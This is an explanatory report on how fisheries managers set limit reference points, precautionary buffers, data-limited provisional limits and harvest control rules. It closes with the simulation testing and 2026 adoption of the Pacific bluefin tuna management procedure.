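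Fisheries management has since moved closer to the treaty's standard. The United States typically counts any rate above FMSY as overfishing and sets catch limits below that level to allow for scientific uncertainty. New Zealand lets managers aim for FMSY but no higher. ICES still uses FMSY as a target, but lowers it if fishing at that rate would carry more than a 5 percent risk of pushing the stock below Blim. Winker and colleagues want ICES to make FMSY an upper limit instead.

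ICCAT now has a compromise for Atlantic bluefin tuna. Under ICCAT (2022), each of the two stocks should have at least a 60 percent chance of being neither overfished nor subject to overfishing, and ICCAT (2023) kept that figure. The fleets may therefore exceed FMSY less often than a simple target would allow, but far more often than a "very low" risk would.

### The ICES buffer

Managers need to know what to do when a stock estimate is above the limit but not far above it. ICES uses a second, higher biomass called Bpa, for "precautionary approach":

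Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ measures the uncertainty in the latest estimate of spawning biomass. It is the standard error of the estimate's logarithm, so a σ of 0.2 means a typical error of roughly 20 percent. The 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, in which only 5 percent of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard errors below the mean. Magnusson explains in *Bpa from Blim*, a note accompanying assessment software, that comparing the estimate with Bpa tests whether scientists are at least 95 percent sure that the stock is above Blim.

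Suppose the invented stock has a limit of 200 and scientists estimate its biomass at 300.

| σ | Bpa (thousand tonnes) | Chance that the stock is really below 200 | Does an estimate of 300 trigger action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 278 | 2% | No |
| 0.3 | 328 | 9% | Yes |

The same estimate triggers action only when its uncertainty, σ, is above about 0.25. The buffer therefore quantifies the extra caution that Article 6(2) requires when data are uncertain. It also gives fishing states a reason to pay for surveys, because reducing σ from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the trigger by 50 thousand tonnes. For the hake stock, σ is 0.147 and Bpa is 78,405 tonnes, 27 percent above Blim. For blackspot seabream, one of the stocks that Winker and colleagues studied, Bpa is 67 percent above Blim.

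For most stocks, ICES also uses Bpa as the point below which it advises a lower fishing mortality. How much lower depends on the harvest control rule.

The buffer protects only against errors that σ captures. With a σ of 0.2, Bpa is 39 percent above the limit, so if scientists overestimate the stock by 40 percent, the stock can be below the limit when their estimate reaches Bpa. Scientists can also be confident in a model that is wrong, as they were in the northern cod assessments of the 1980s, and a σ calculated from such a model might be small. The formula treats Blim as exact, although scientists have to estimate that too.

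### Putting a number on "very low"

Regional bodies have interpreted the treaty's "very low" risk very differently. ICES uses 5 percent. Since 2013 it has judged every management plan by the probability that spawning biomass will be below Blim, according to ICES's *Criteria for defining multi-annual plans as precautionary*. The European Union wrote the same 5 percent into its Baltic plan as a legal safeguard (FishSec 2025, a paper from environmental groups). ICCAT accepts up to 15 percent for bluefin tuna. New Zealand accepts 10 percent for its soft limit and 2 percent for its hard limit.

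The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), which manages the world's largest tuna fishery, has been willing to consider the highest risk. In 2016 it agreed to consider harvest control rules with a risk of between 0 and 20 percent, according to WCPFC's *Timeline of Harvest Strategy Development for Four Tuna Stocks in the WCPO* (2025). Few people would call a one-in-five risk "very low", the term used in the commission's own 2014 measure on harvest strategies, as noted in a proposal to WCPFC. However, the commission had only agreed to consider risks of up to 20 percent and had not committed itself to a risk that high.

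These percentages mean little without the limits they refer to. Suppose the invented stock's biomass varies over the long run around a middle value, with a spread of 0.4 measured in the same way as σ. The last column of the table gives the lowest middle value that would satisfy each rule. For ICES, the column uses the white anglerfish limit of 10 percent of unfished biomass.

| Rule | Limit (thousand tonnes) | Accepted risk | Middle value needed (thousand tonnes) |
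|---|---|---|---|
| ICES, white anglerfish | 100 | 5% | 193 |
| WCPFC, highest risk considered | 200 | 20% | 280 |
| ICCAT, bluefin tuna | 200 | 15% | 303 |
| New Zealand, soft limit | 250 | 10% | 417 |

ICES accepts the smallest risk in the table but requires the fewest fish, because its limit is so low. With a limit of 200, its 5 percent standard would require 386. Each body also has other objectives that may call for a larger stock, so the table compares only limits and risks, not the condition of the fisheries.

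A risk figure also depends on the simulation that produced it. ICES has calculated reference points for about three quarters of its data-rich stocks with a program called EQSIM, which in its usual form applies a constant fishing mortality and leaves out the delay between collecting data and setting a catch limit. Winker and colleagues retested four stocks with a method that includes the delay and errors in the stock estimate. For three of them, the ICES value carried a risk above 5 percent. To meet the 5 percent standard, fishing mortality had to fall from 0.53 to 0.37 for black-bellied anglerfish, but only from 0.20 to 0.18 for white anglerfish. Four stocks are a small sample, and the new method is a shortcut that doesn't refit the full assessment each year. But ICES's *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference point* also recommended including the delay.

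For a badly depleted stock, no catch limit can meet a 5 percent standard. ICES advised zero catch of North Sea cod for 2026 but still estimated a 44 percent chance that the southern part of the stock would be below Blim in 2027, according to WeAreAquaculture's *ICES advises zero catch for North Sea cod in 2026*. Managers of such a stock need a recovery plan and an estimate of how fast the risk will fall.

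### Limits that move with the model

States can agree on a limit in advance only if it stays fixed for a while, but scientists recalculate limits when they revise their models. The 2022 ICES workshop reviewed 79 stocks and found that reference points changed fairly often, sometimes by a lot. Because ICES calculates Bpa from Blim, and lowers FMSY when the risk of reaching Blim is too high, one revision can change all three. The advised catch may then change even if the estimated number of fish does not.

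For example, scientists reviewed the management rules for North Sea herring in 2024 and 2025, found the old estimates not precautionary enough, and cut FMSY from 0.32 to 0.23. According to WeAreAquaculture's *ICES recommends 30% reduction in North Sea herring quota for 2026*, this cut was the main reason for the lowest catch advice since 2011, though the spawning stock had also shrunk.

The stock estimate can change as well. In 2024 scientists expected Greenland halibut in the northeast Arctic to fall below Bpa that year. They later revised their estimates upward and concluded that the stock was still above Bpa, according to Havforskningsinstituttet's *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026*. The revision would have given a government that had cut its catch in 2024 grounds to complain, and would have made delaying the cut look wise, though only by luck.

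A regional body can decide in advance when and how it will review a limit, so that members cannot demand a review just because a cut is due. Keeping the same numbers permanently would not solve the problem, since the old herring value allowed too much fishing. ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities 2022* (2022) treats reference points based on MSY as valid for up to five to ten years and calls for regular reviews.

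### Changes in the ocean

ICES treats reference points as valid for a limited time, mainly because the sea changes. Calculating MSY means assuming that a stock will keep growing and breeding much as it has in the past. The Dublin group examined records from Mediterranean and Atlantic tuna traps going back 200 to 400 years and found that bluefin catches rose and fell over long periods, apparently from natural causes. NAFO's scientists found that many of their stocks had become less productive for unknown reasons, and that their reference points depended heavily on which years they used.

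Suppose the invented stock has fallen to 180 thousand tonnes, and scientists suspect that the ocean can now support an unfished stock of only 600 thousand tonnes, down from 1,000. If so, MSY would be 60, the biomass that produces it would be 300, and a limit at 40 percent of that biomass would be 120. The stock is below the old limit of 200 but would be well above the new one.

If the ocean has changed and managers keep the old figures, they will try to rebuild the stock to 500, where it can now support a catch of only 33 thousand tonnes a year, and they will give up 27 thousand tonnes a year by doing so. If overfishing caused the decline and managers adopt the new figures, they will allow fishing at a rate of 0.2 on a depleted stock. The stock will grow by 23 in the first year, instead of the 59 it would have grown with the fishery closed. It still recovers in this simple model, but it spends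 longer at a size where one bad spawning season could do serious harm.

Scientists often can't tell for years whether fishing or ocean conditions caused a stock's decline, and fishing states have an interest in blaming the ocean. ICCAT's limit for bluefin tuna is 40 percent of a "dynamic" biomass at MSY, which scientists recalculate as recruitment changes. This avoids a dispute over each revision, but a long decline in recruitment will also lower the limit, even if fishing contributed to the decline.

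### Limits chosen to suit catches

A government that cannot change the science may still be able to choose which reference point to use. ICES normally bases its advice on MSY where it can, but it also publishes catch options based on Bpa and the matching limit on fishing mortality. These usually allow larger catches, because they aim only to keep a stock out of danger. ClientEarth's *Caution! A TAC-Setter's Guide to the 'Precautionary Approach'* (2020), a briefing from an environmental law group, describes how the European Commission asked for advice on this basis for plaice in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. The 2019 figure was 15,237 tonnes, compared with 9,338 under the MSY approach. The Commission got the higher figure without any change to the limits, by asking for advice that treated the danger boundary as a target.

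Limits can also drift toward current conditions without political pressure. If scientists base Blim on the lowest recorded biomass, and records begin after decades of heavy fishing, the limit will reflect an already depleted stock. The ICES workshop that recommended including the delay also wanted scientists to express each Blim as a percentage of unfished biomass as a check. Where the usual method gives an unreasonable result, they could set the limit directly as such a percentage.

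Regional bodies and governments also differ over who sets the limit. In Canada, scientists set it through peer review. The Dublin group proposed that ICCAT's scientists calculate the possible limits without any "hidden" factors to make them more or less cautious, and that ICCAT's member governments then choose the limit and the acceptable risk. Governments that want larger catches could still pick a low limit, but they would have to do so openly, knowing the scientists' estimate of the risk.

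## Setting provisional limits when data are poor or absent

Most of the stocks on which ICES gives advice lack the data these calculations need. ICES (2022) advised on more than 250 fish and shellfish stocks and classed over 60 percent of them as data-limited, meaning they had no full assessment, reference points or short-term forecast. The Fish Stocks Agreement still requires a reference point for such a stock, even if scientists have to use one from another stock.

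### What paragraph 6 requires

When the information for determining reference points is "poor or absent", paragraph 6 of Annex II requires States to set provisional ones, which they may base on "similar and better-known stocks". States must also monitor the fishery more closely so that they can revise the provisional points as better information comes in.

Annex II does not give a provisional limit less force than a calculated one, so states must still decide beforehand what they will do if the stock crosses it. But paragraph 6 sets no deadline for choosing or revising the limit, and it does not specify how much more cautious states should be when data are poor or who pays for the monitoring. Annex I requires states to collect catch and effort data and to help developing states do so, but it does not specify an amount of funding.

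### Borrowing from a similar stock

Analogy works best when scientists know how a species grows and breeds but have not seen how it responds to heavy fishing. Brouwer and Hamer (2021), in *Appropriate LRPs for Southwest Pacific Ocean Striped Marlin and Other Billfish*, compared striped marlin and swordfish with the main tunas that WCPFC manages. Striped marlin resembled most of the tunas in growth, lifespan, natural death rate and age at maturity, and swordfish was only slightly less productive. They suggested that the tunas' limit of 20 percent of unfished biomass could apply to both species until WCPFC agreed on objectives for them. Scientists know too little about shortbilled spearfish to make the same comparison.

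Two species with similar growth and lifespans can still need different limits, because the right limit depends heavily on how well a stock breeds when few adults are left. Scientists can rarely measure this unless fishing has already depleted the stock. The fisheries scientist Pamela Mace explored the effect in a model population in 1994, as summarized in the Ministry of Fisheries' *Operational Guidelines for New Zealand's Harvest Strategy Standard* (2007). The share of unfished biomass that produces MSY depended strongly on how well the modeled stock bred at low numbers, and barely on its natural death rate or growth rate.

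In the same model, FMSY was between 16 and 48 percent of the fishing rate that would eventually wipe out the stock. For the invented stock in the earlier sections, it is 50 percent. Managers who assumed 50 percent for a stock whose true figure was 16 percent would let the fleet fish at about three times FMSY.

### Default fractions of unfished biomass

If no single stock is similar enough, managers can use a typical value for a group of species. New Zealand's guidelines group species by productivity for this purpose.

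| Productivity | Examples | Biomass assumed to produce MSY (% of unfished) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sardine, anchovy | 20–35 |
| Medium | Cod, hake | 30–45 |
| Low | Many sharks | 35–50 |
| Very low | Orange roughy | Over 45 |

The soft limit is half of this biomass or 20 percent of unfished biomass, whichever is higher. For a sardine, half would be at most 17.5 percent, so the 20 percent minimum applies. For a shark, the limit could be as high as 25 percent. The choice of group therefore changes the limit less than it changes the biomass in the table.

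The Ministry of Fisheries' *Harvest Strategy Standard for New Zealand Fisheries* (2008) requires officials to justify any departure from its defaults. It also calls for more conservative limits where information is poor, but doesn't specify by how much. It counts a limit as breached only when the stock is more likely than not to be below it, so an estimate just above the soft limit doesn't trigger a formal rebuilding plan, however uncertain the estimate is. Managers should already be acting by then to return the stock to its target. The ICES buffer, by contrast, increases with uncertainty.

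WCPFC's scientists agreed on a scheme that sets limits according to three levels of knowledge about a stock, which Greenpeace (2012) described in a submission to the commission. If scientists can reliably estimate how well a stock breeds at low numbers, the biomass limit is the level that produces MSY. If they can't, it is 20 percent of unfished biomass. If they also know little about the species' basic biology, the biomass limit stays at 20 percent but there is no limit on fishing mortality. In 2012 no species qualified for the top level, and skipjack was at the lowest.

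Under this scheme, knowing less can lead to a looser limit. Scientists estimated that yellowfin produces MSY at 25 to 34 percent of unfished adult biomass, so better knowledge of its breeding would have raised its limit from 20 percent into that range. The scheme had a good scientific reason, because an MSY estimate based on a guess about breeding is unreliable. Most of the scientific committee wanted a lower accepted risk for skipjack (5 percent) than for yellowfin (10 percent), which would have restored some caution, but the members did not reach consensus.

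### Surveys and catch lengths

A default fraction is of little use if nobody can estimate the stock's current or unfished biomass. Scientists may still have a survey index, which is the average catch of a research vessel fishing the same way each year. It shows whether the stock is growing or shrinking, but not how many fish there are.

ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) sorts stocks into six categories. Stocks in categories 1 and 2 have population models. Those in category 3 have a survey or similar index that shows a trend, and those in category 4 have a reliable catch history or, for Norway lobster, some information on density. Category 5 stocks have only landings data or a short run of catches. Category 6 stocks are those that fleets land in negligible amounts or catch by accident.

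For many category 3 stocks, ICES now multiplies the previous catch advice by four numbers. In the manual for the *cat3advice* software, Fischer (2025) works through the calculation for plaice in the western English Channel, where the previous advice was 1,742 tonnes.

| Factor | How scientists calculate it | Plaice |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Average index of the last two years, divided by that of the three years before | 0.74 |
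| Fish length | Average length in the catch (319 mm), divided by the length expected at a sustainable fishing rate (344 mm) | 0.93 |
| Safeguard | Latest index divided by a trigger value, but never more than 1 | 1.00 |
| Precautionary multiplier | 0.95 or 0.90, depending on how fast the species grows | 0.95 |

Multiplying these together gives 1,134 tonnes, a cut of 35 percent. ICES limits cuts to 30 percent while the index is above its trigger, so it advised 1,219 tonnes a year for 2023 and 2024. The limit does not apply when the index is below the trigger.

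The trigger is 1.4 times the lowest index on record. Fischer instructs users to calculate it once and keep it fixed. If they recalculated it after every new low, the index could never fall below about 71 percent of the trigger, so the safeguard could never cut the advised catch by more than 29 percent, even if the stock were collapsing.

Fischer and colleagues tested an early version of the rule on 29 simulated stocks with a wide range of life histories. Its performance varied greatly between stocks and depended heavily on k, the rate at which a fish approaches its full length. Stocks with a k above 0.32 a year had a high probability of collapse, and the current rule has no multiplier for such fast-growing species. For slower-growing species, ICES sets the multiplier at 0.95 if k is below 0.2 and 0.90 if it is between 0.2 and 0.32, to keep the stock above its biomass limit with 95 percent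 probability. These figures are reliable only if the real stock behaves like the simulated ones, so this method also depends on analogy.

Without good length data, scientists can drop the length factor. Fischer calls this version a last resort because it has no target. If a depleted stock stops shrinking, the trend factor returns to 1 even if the stock is still too small to be healthy.

### Catch rates and catch records

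Without a survey, managers can use the fleet's catch rates. New Zealand does this for rock lobster. Its target is the catch rate from a period when both catches and catch rates were high. The Ministry of Fisheries warns against this method where boats can keep up high catch rates on a depleted stock, as trawlers did on northern cod.

If only catch records exist, the guidelines set the limit by multiplying the average catch over a suitable period by a factor between 0.6 and 1. The factor is lowest for species with high natural death rates, whose numbers fluctuate most. A short-lived species with an average catch of 1,000 tonnes might get a limit of 600 tonnes. This is a reasonable stopgap for a stock that has supported steady catches for decades, but a poor one for a fishery that is still expanding, where high catches may only reflect how fast the fleet is depleting the stock.

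### A worked example

Suppose a regional body has one yearly survey of a stock, and the latest index is 45 percent of the first one. Managers of a similar, better-known stock act when its index falls to 40 percent. The body borrows that trigger and raises it by a fifth, to 48 percent, because it knows less about its own stock. The index is already below 48 percent, so members must take the action they agreed on beforehand. The table shows how the result depends on the margin.

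| Margin | Trigger (% of first index) | Does 45% trigger action? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | No |
| 20 percent | 48 | Yes |
| 40 percent, as in the ICES survey rule | 56 | Yes |
| 100 percent, a Mediterranean default | 80 | Yes |

The last margin comes from the General Fisheries Commission for the Mediterranean's *Framework for describing stock status and providing management advice* (2014). Scientists following it assume a typical error of 40 percent when they cannot estimate the error in a biomass figure, and this puts the threshold at about twice the limit.

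A margin of 20 percent is smaller than the 27 percent ICES used for the fully assessed hake stock in the previous section, but it is still useful here. If the survey has a typical error of 20 percent, there is a 28 percent chance that the stock is really below 40 percent of its starting level, and without a margin the body would do nothing.

The timing of the first survey also matters. If fleets had already halved the stock by then, a trigger set at 48 percent of the first index would be only 24 percent of unfished biomass. For the invented stock, that would be 240 thousand tonnes instead of 480 thousand.

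The response could still be mild. If members used the ICES safeguard, they would multiply the catch by 45/48, a cut of about 6 percent, and would halve it only once the index had fallen to 24 percent.

### Poor analogues and outdated defaults

A default that suits a group of species can still be wrong for some of them. For rockfish on the US west coast, managers used a default fishing rate that lets an average young fish produce 50 percent of the spawn it would produce without fishing. A 2002 study cited by the Ministry of Fisheries found that for the least resilient species, the rate giving the largest catch might keep spawn production as high as 70 percent of the unfished level. The default may therefore have allowed too much fishing of the species least able to withstand it. If fishing stays within a borrowed limit but an abundance index keeps falling, or the fish caught keep getting shorter,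 the limit may have come from a poor analogue.

Defaults can also become outdated. Until the early 1990s, scientists thought it cautious to assume that FMSY equals a stock's natural death rate. Later studies increasingly found that FMSY was lower. New Zealand's 2008 standard still allowed the assumption for new fisheries, with the contrary evidence in a footnote.

New Zealand's Ministry of Fisheries planned to review the standard within five years. In a 2008 briefing, it had noted a trend abroad toward considering closing fisheries at 20 percent of unfished biomass, twice New Zealand's hard limit, but judged that adopting this was "not practicable" at the time. Brouwer and Hamer still listed the hard limit as 10 percent in 2021. Officials may have had good reasons to keep it, but they had based their objection to 20 percent on conditions 13 years earlier.

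ICES has also been slow to replace interim methods. It introduced its rules for data-limited stocks in 2012 and ten years later was still using them for every stock in categories 4 to 6 and for many in category 3. If provisional limits automatically became stricter after a set date, members would have a reason to pay for revising them.

Scientists considered striped marlin and swordfish in their 2011 work on limits, but by August 2021 WCPFC had not adopted a limit for any western Pacific billfish. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 6, under which poor information is a reason to set a provisional value.

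### Who pays for better data

Monitoring of the same billfish was also weak. Brouwer and Hamer found that logbooks often recorded most billfish species poorly, and they recommended more observers for every group they considered, particularly on high-seas vessels. Observers cost money, and a fleet that catches marlin while fishing for tuna gains little from counting them. If scientists request the same missing data year after year, nobody is paying for the enhanced monitoring that paragraph 6 requires.

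Some states may also benefit from the gaps in the data. A state has little reason to improve its records if the result could be a lower catch limit, though poor logbooks don't prove that anyone is hiding catches. The incentive is strongest where managers can't act without a full assessment. In February 2008, New Zealand's High Court interpreted the country's main rule for setting catch limits to require estimates of both current biomass and the biomass that produces MSY. This effectively ruled out the alternative methods that officials had used since 1986. Parliament amended the law that year so that the minister must set a limit even when scientists can't estimate those figures reliably.

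GFCM's framework, like the ICES buffer, is more restrictive when scientists know less. The invented stock has a biomass limit of 200 thousand tonnes. Its threshold is about 400 thousand tonnes if scientists can't estimate the error, but 278 thousand if they can show that it is typically 20 percent. When scientists have a reference point only for biomass, the most permissive advice for a healthy stock is not to increase fishing mortality. When they also have one for fishing mortality, and the stock passes both tests, GFCM allows them to evaluate opportunities for more fishing.

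This approach is hard on developing countries that cannot afford surveys, which makes the aid promised in Annex I important. It also makes everyone who fishes the stock share the catch cut caused by one member's missing data. If ten states have equal shares and one withholds its records, that state bears only a tenth of the cut. A regional body can correct this by reducing the quota of the state that failed to report. According to Swan, the treaty's 2023 review conference proposed sanctions of this general kind, along with incentives, among the ways to deal with late or incomplete data.

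## Writing the harvest control rule and testing it by simulation

After states agree on a limit and an acceptable risk, they must still decide how many tonnes to catch each year. A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns an estimate of a stock's size into a catch or effort limit. The formula is usually simple, but its performance over decades of late data and mistaken estimates is much harder to predict, so scientists first test it on simulated stocks.

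### The sloping rule

Under a common kind of rule, fleets fish at a full rate while the stock is above a trigger biomass. Below the trigger the rate falls in a straight line, and at the limit fishing stops. Between the trigger and the limit,

rate = full rate × (B − limit) / (trigger − limit).

Suppose the states that share the invented stock choose a trigger of 400 thousand tonnes, a limit of 200 thousand tonnes and a full rate of 0.16.

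| Estimated biomass (thousand tonnes) | Fishing mortality allowed | Catch limit (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.16 | 80 |
| 400 | 0.16 | 64 |
| 350 | 0.12 | 42 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 24 |
| 250 | 0.04 | 10 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

When the biomass falls by a quarter, from 400 to 300, the catch falls by more than 60 percent, because the fleets take a smaller share of a smaller stock. A stock of 300 normally grows by 84 a year, so a catch of 24 leaves 60 to rebuild the stock.

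Members could instead fish at the full rate down to the limit and then close the fishery. An estimate of 201 would allow a catch of 32 and an estimate of 199 would allow none, so delegations would have good reason to dispute the estimate. With a slope, the catch is already close to zero near the limit, so a small change in the estimate matters much less.

### Stability clauses

A 60 percent cut in one year would leave boats and processing plants idle, so members often add a stability clause that caps each change in the catch limit. Suppose the clause for the invented stock limits each cut to 20 percent. When the stock drops from 400 to 300, the catch limit falls only from 64 to 51.2. Fishing mortality is then about 0.17, which is above the full rate, so the fleets would be fishing a depleted stock harder than a healthy one.

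The damage depends on why the stock fell. With a catch of 64, a stock of 400 should have grown by 32, so a drop to 300 suggests that the fish are breeding or surviving badly. If growth is half its normal level, a stock of 300 adds 42 a year. It would gain 18 under the rule alone, but lose 9 under the capped catch. Members would need five successive cuts of 20 percent to bring the limit from 64 to below 24.

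Still, a cap does more than protect jobs. It also limits unnecessary cuts when scientists underestimate the stock. The rule's slope magnifies errors in the estimate, so if the stock is really at 400 but scientists estimate 330, the rule cuts the catch from 64 to 34. But a cap also slows the response to a real decline.

One compromise is to suspend the cap when the stock is below its limit. For the invented stock, this would still allow dangerously high catches just above the limit. If the biomass fell from 400 to 210, the cap would allow a catch of 51.2, a rate of 0.24, while the rule alone would allow a catch of less than 2. Suspending the cap below the trigger would prevent this, but the industry would lose its protection from all the cuts along the slope. The best choice depends on how often the estimates are wrong and how fast the stock can fall, so members can't work it out from the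 formula alone.

### Testing rules on simulated stocks

In management strategy evaluation, scientists use computer simulation to test a harvest control rule before anyone fishes under it. They test the whole management procedure, meaning the rule together with the data and estimation method that provide its inputs.

Pacific bluefin tuna is a recent example. The species forms one stock across the North Pacific, which WCPFC manages in the west and the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC) manages in the east. Overfishing reduced its spawning biomass to 2 percent of the unfished level in 2009 and 2010. Stricter catch limits helped it recover past 20 percent in 2021, and the two commissions then wanted a long-term rule. Their scientific adviser on the stock, the International Scientific Committee (ISC) for North Pacific tuna, tested 16 candidate rules. ISC's *Pacific Bluefin Tuna Management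 Strategy Evaluation* (2025) describes the method.

The scientists first built 20 simulated versions of the stock, which differed in natural death rate, growth and ability to breed at low numbers. They discarded versions that could not reproduce past data and treated the rest as equally plausible. The computer then generated catch records, fish sizes and catch rates from each simulated stock, with errors like those in real data. A simplified assessment model estimated the stock from these data alone, and the candidate rule turned the estimate into a catch limit for the next three years. The simulated fleets caught that amount plus an allowance for discarded fish, the stock grew or shrank, and the cycle repeated until the run had covered 23 years.

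The simulation also included the delay between collecting data and setting a limit. Data up to June 2024 determined catches from January 2026. Winker and colleagues had found that leaving out this delay can make a fishing rate look safer than it is. After the scientists removed runs in which the estimation model failed, 78 random sequences of good and bad spawning years remained for each combination of rule and simulated stock, or about 25,000 simulated histories in all.

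They scored the rules against objectives that the commissions had chosen:

| Objective | Test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Less than a 20 percent chance of falling below the biomass limit |
| Fishing pressure | At or below the target rate at least half the time |
| Stability | Catch limits change by no more than 25 percent between periods, unless the stock is below its limit |
| Yield | The largest medium-term and long-term catches, shared fairly between east and west |

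All 16 rules had less than a 10 percent chance of letting the stock fall below 7.7 percent of unfished biomass, which IATTC uses as an interim limit for tropical tunas. Fourteen kept the chance of falling below 20 percent of unfished biomass under one in five. The other two, which had the highest target fishing rate, did not. In general, the rules that kept the most fish in the sea gave the lowest catches.

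Less obviously, rules that set the lower threshold high, at 15 or 20 percent of unfished biomass, produced sudden collapses in the catch more often. The simulated stocks crossed these thresholds more often, and each crossing suspended the cap and brought a severe cut. The cap applied again during the recovery, so fishing stayed low even when the stock rebuilt quickly. A catch limit that has fallen to a quarter of its old level needs seven increases of 25 percent to recover.

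Every rule met the stability objective, but this means little because every rule already contained the 25 percent cap. The safety results are also hard to compare, because the commissions had not agreed on a limit and ISC measured each rule against that rule's own limit. A rule with a limit at 20 percent of unfished biomass therefore faced a harder test than one with a limit at 6.3 percent. Comparisons at a common level, such as 7.7 or 20 percent, are more useful. The scientists did not choose among the rules, since the choice depends on how much catch members will give up for a larger stock.

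### The Pacific bluefin rule

The members could not agree on any of the 16 rules in 2025. At a meeting in Newport Beach, California, in March 2026, they asked the scientists to consider a new one. The text is in the *Chairs' Summary of the 11th Joint IATTC and WCPFC-NC Working Group Meeting* (2026). NC is WCPFC's Northern Committee.

The bluefin rule defines fishing intensity as the share of an average young fish's potential spawn that is lost to fishing. At the target intensity of 0.725, the fish produces 27.5 percent of the spawn it would produce without fishing. Fleets may fish at this intensity while spawning biomass is at least 20 percent of its unfished level. Below that, the allowed intensity falls in a straight line, reaching 0.30 at 7.7 percent of unfished biomass.

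Unlike the rule for the invented stock, this one never closes the fishery. Below 7.7 percent, the fleets may keep fishing at an intensity of 0.30. Members also decided in August to call 7.7 percent the "second control point" and not a limit reference point, as the United States preferred. A control point is where the rule changes, while a reference point is used to judge the result, and the two can have different values. But the change leaves the procedure with nothing called a limit, and the Fish Stocks Agreement requires a "very low" risk only for crossing limits. The procedure aims for at least a 90 percent chance of staying above the second control point, so it accepts up to a 10 percent risk of falling below it.

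Members proposed the new rule before anyone had simulated it. ISC's *Report of the Pacific Bluefin Tuna Working Group* (2026) says the scientists could not run a full test before the July meeting. They expected the rule to perform between earlier candidates 7 and 8 because its target lay between theirs.

| | Rule 7 | Rule 8 | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (spawn per young fish, % of unfished) | 25 | 30 | 27.5 |
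| Upper threshold (% of unfished biomass) | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Lower threshold (% of unfished biomass) | None | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Lowest fishing intensity | 0 | 0.035 | 0.30 |
| Years between catch limits | 3 | 3 | 2 |

That is a reasonable guess for a healthy stock but not for a badly depleted one. Below about 6 percent of unfished biomass, the new rule allows more fishing than either of the others. ISC also noted that it had never simulated a two-year cycle, but it expected a shorter cycle to help because the catch limit would respond sooner to changes in the stock.

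Members disagreed most over how to divide the fishing between east and west. In July, they met in Nagasaki and could not settle the ratio, according to Islands Business' *Pacific tuna bodies lock in unified bluefin management rules* (2026). In August they agreed that western fleets would account for 80 percent of the fishery's impact on the stock in 2027–28, and that this share would fall by one percentage point in each of the next two periods. The dispute was about who would catch the fish, since the ratio had barely affected the safety of the stock in the simulations.

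IATTC adopted the procedure at a meeting that ended on 4 September 2026. De Augustinis reported the decision in *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help* (2026) and quoted Dave Gershman of the Pew Charitable Trusts, a US organization that observed the talks: "You want to have these things in place when times are good". In late November, PINA's *Pacific bluefin tuna management plan passes scientific tests, but recruitment risks remain* (2026) reported that two versions of the rule had passed ISC's main tests. WCPFC therefore had these results when it adopted an identical procedure in Port Vila (Ligaiula 2026, *WCPFC23 adopts new management rules for Pacific bluefin tuna*), but IATTC had voted without them. The procedure takes effect in both areas on 1 January 2027.

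Both commissions have to adopt new catch limits every two years, although news reports describe the management procedure's catch cuts as automatic. The procedure requires these limits to be "consistent with the MP output", the figure it produces, but a commission that cannot agree on a limit could still delay a cut.

A two-year cycle doesn't guarantee recent data either. The scientists calculated the first catch limits from data up to June 2024, and those limits will apply until the end of 2028, when the newest data will be four and a half years old. The next run of the procedure is due in 2028, and the commissions will review the whole procedure in 2032.

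### The temporary change to the cap

The bluefin procedure limits changes in each part of the catch to 25 percent between two-year periods, unless the stock is below the second control point. Members would need three successive cuts to halve a catch limit, and the third would take effect four years after the first. When the stock is between 7.7 and 20 percent of unfished biomass, the cap can therefore keep fishing above the level set by the slope, as it did for the invented stock.

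For 2027–28 only, members raised the cap to 35 percent. The rule would have allowed western fleets to catch at least 25 percent more large fish than before, but the cap had limited them to 14,836 tonnes a year. Raising it added 1,187 tonnes. Under IATTC's *Interim Pacific Bluefin Tuna Management Procedure* (2026), a proposal from Japan, the United States and Mexico, 40 tonnes of this would go to the United States in the western Pacific. The other 1,147 would move to the eastern Pacific, where they would count as 757 tonnes because of differences in the fish caught there.

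The extra catch is only about 3 percent of the total the scientists calculated for the rule, so it probably poses little danger to a recovering stock. The precedent is more worrying, because members loosened a safeguard before the procedure took effect, apparently to help settle a dispute over shares. If a 35 percent increase proves to be a mistake, the normal cap allows a cut of only 25 percent in the next period, which would leave the catch limit slightly higher than before the increase. The Pew Charitable Trusts urged members not to make further ad hoc changes and to accept cuts when the procedure requires them.

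### Poor recruitment

The 2025 tests also included three less likely scenarios: twice as many discards, a gradual improvement in the Taiwanese longline fleet's ability to find fish, and a 40 percent drop in recruitment lasting ten years. The rules performed fairly well in the first two. The second is a useful test because catch rates from improving trawlers had misled scientists about northern cod. All the rules had trouble with the drop in recruitment, and the new rule showed the same weakness in the November tests.

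The delay arises because the estimation model's only index of abundance is the Taiwanese longline catch rate, which tracks fish aged seven and older, although Pacific bluefin are fully mature at five. Without current data on young fish, the model tends to set their numbers at the average. Several years can pass before a run of bad spawning shows up in the estimate, and meanwhile the fleets keep catching young fish from the weak generations.

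Desiree Tommasi, one of the scientists who built the simulations, tried three changes to the procedure. One based the rule on total biomass instead of spawning biomass, and the other two used an index of young fish. ISC reported improvements only from the two that used the index. Adding it to the estimation model made the stock safer and catches larger during a long drop in recruitment. Using it as a separate alarm also helped, because managers began to reduce catches earlier and more gradually. Japan already runs a suitable survey, in which troll boats carry out about 300 fishing operations a year, and it shows no serious recent decline. But the scientists are still checking how well the survey agrees with their other data, so for now it serves only as an alarm.

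### Exceptional circumstances

That alarm is part of the procedure's exceptional-circumstances clause. Such a clause lists conditions under which members may set aside a rule's output. It lets them respond to events nobody simulated, but doesn't let them drop the rule whenever they dislike the catch limit.

The bluefin clause defines exceptional circumstances as events outside the range of scenarios used to test the procedure. It rules out invoking them to make "regular, small adjustments". An annex lists what scientists should check.

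| Indicator | What may count as exceptional | When scientists check |
|---|---|---|
| Spawning biomass and fishing intensity | An estimate outside the simulated range | At each model run or stock assessment |
| Longline catch rate | A value outside the simulated range | Every year |
| Young fish | The index "shows a low trend" | Every year |
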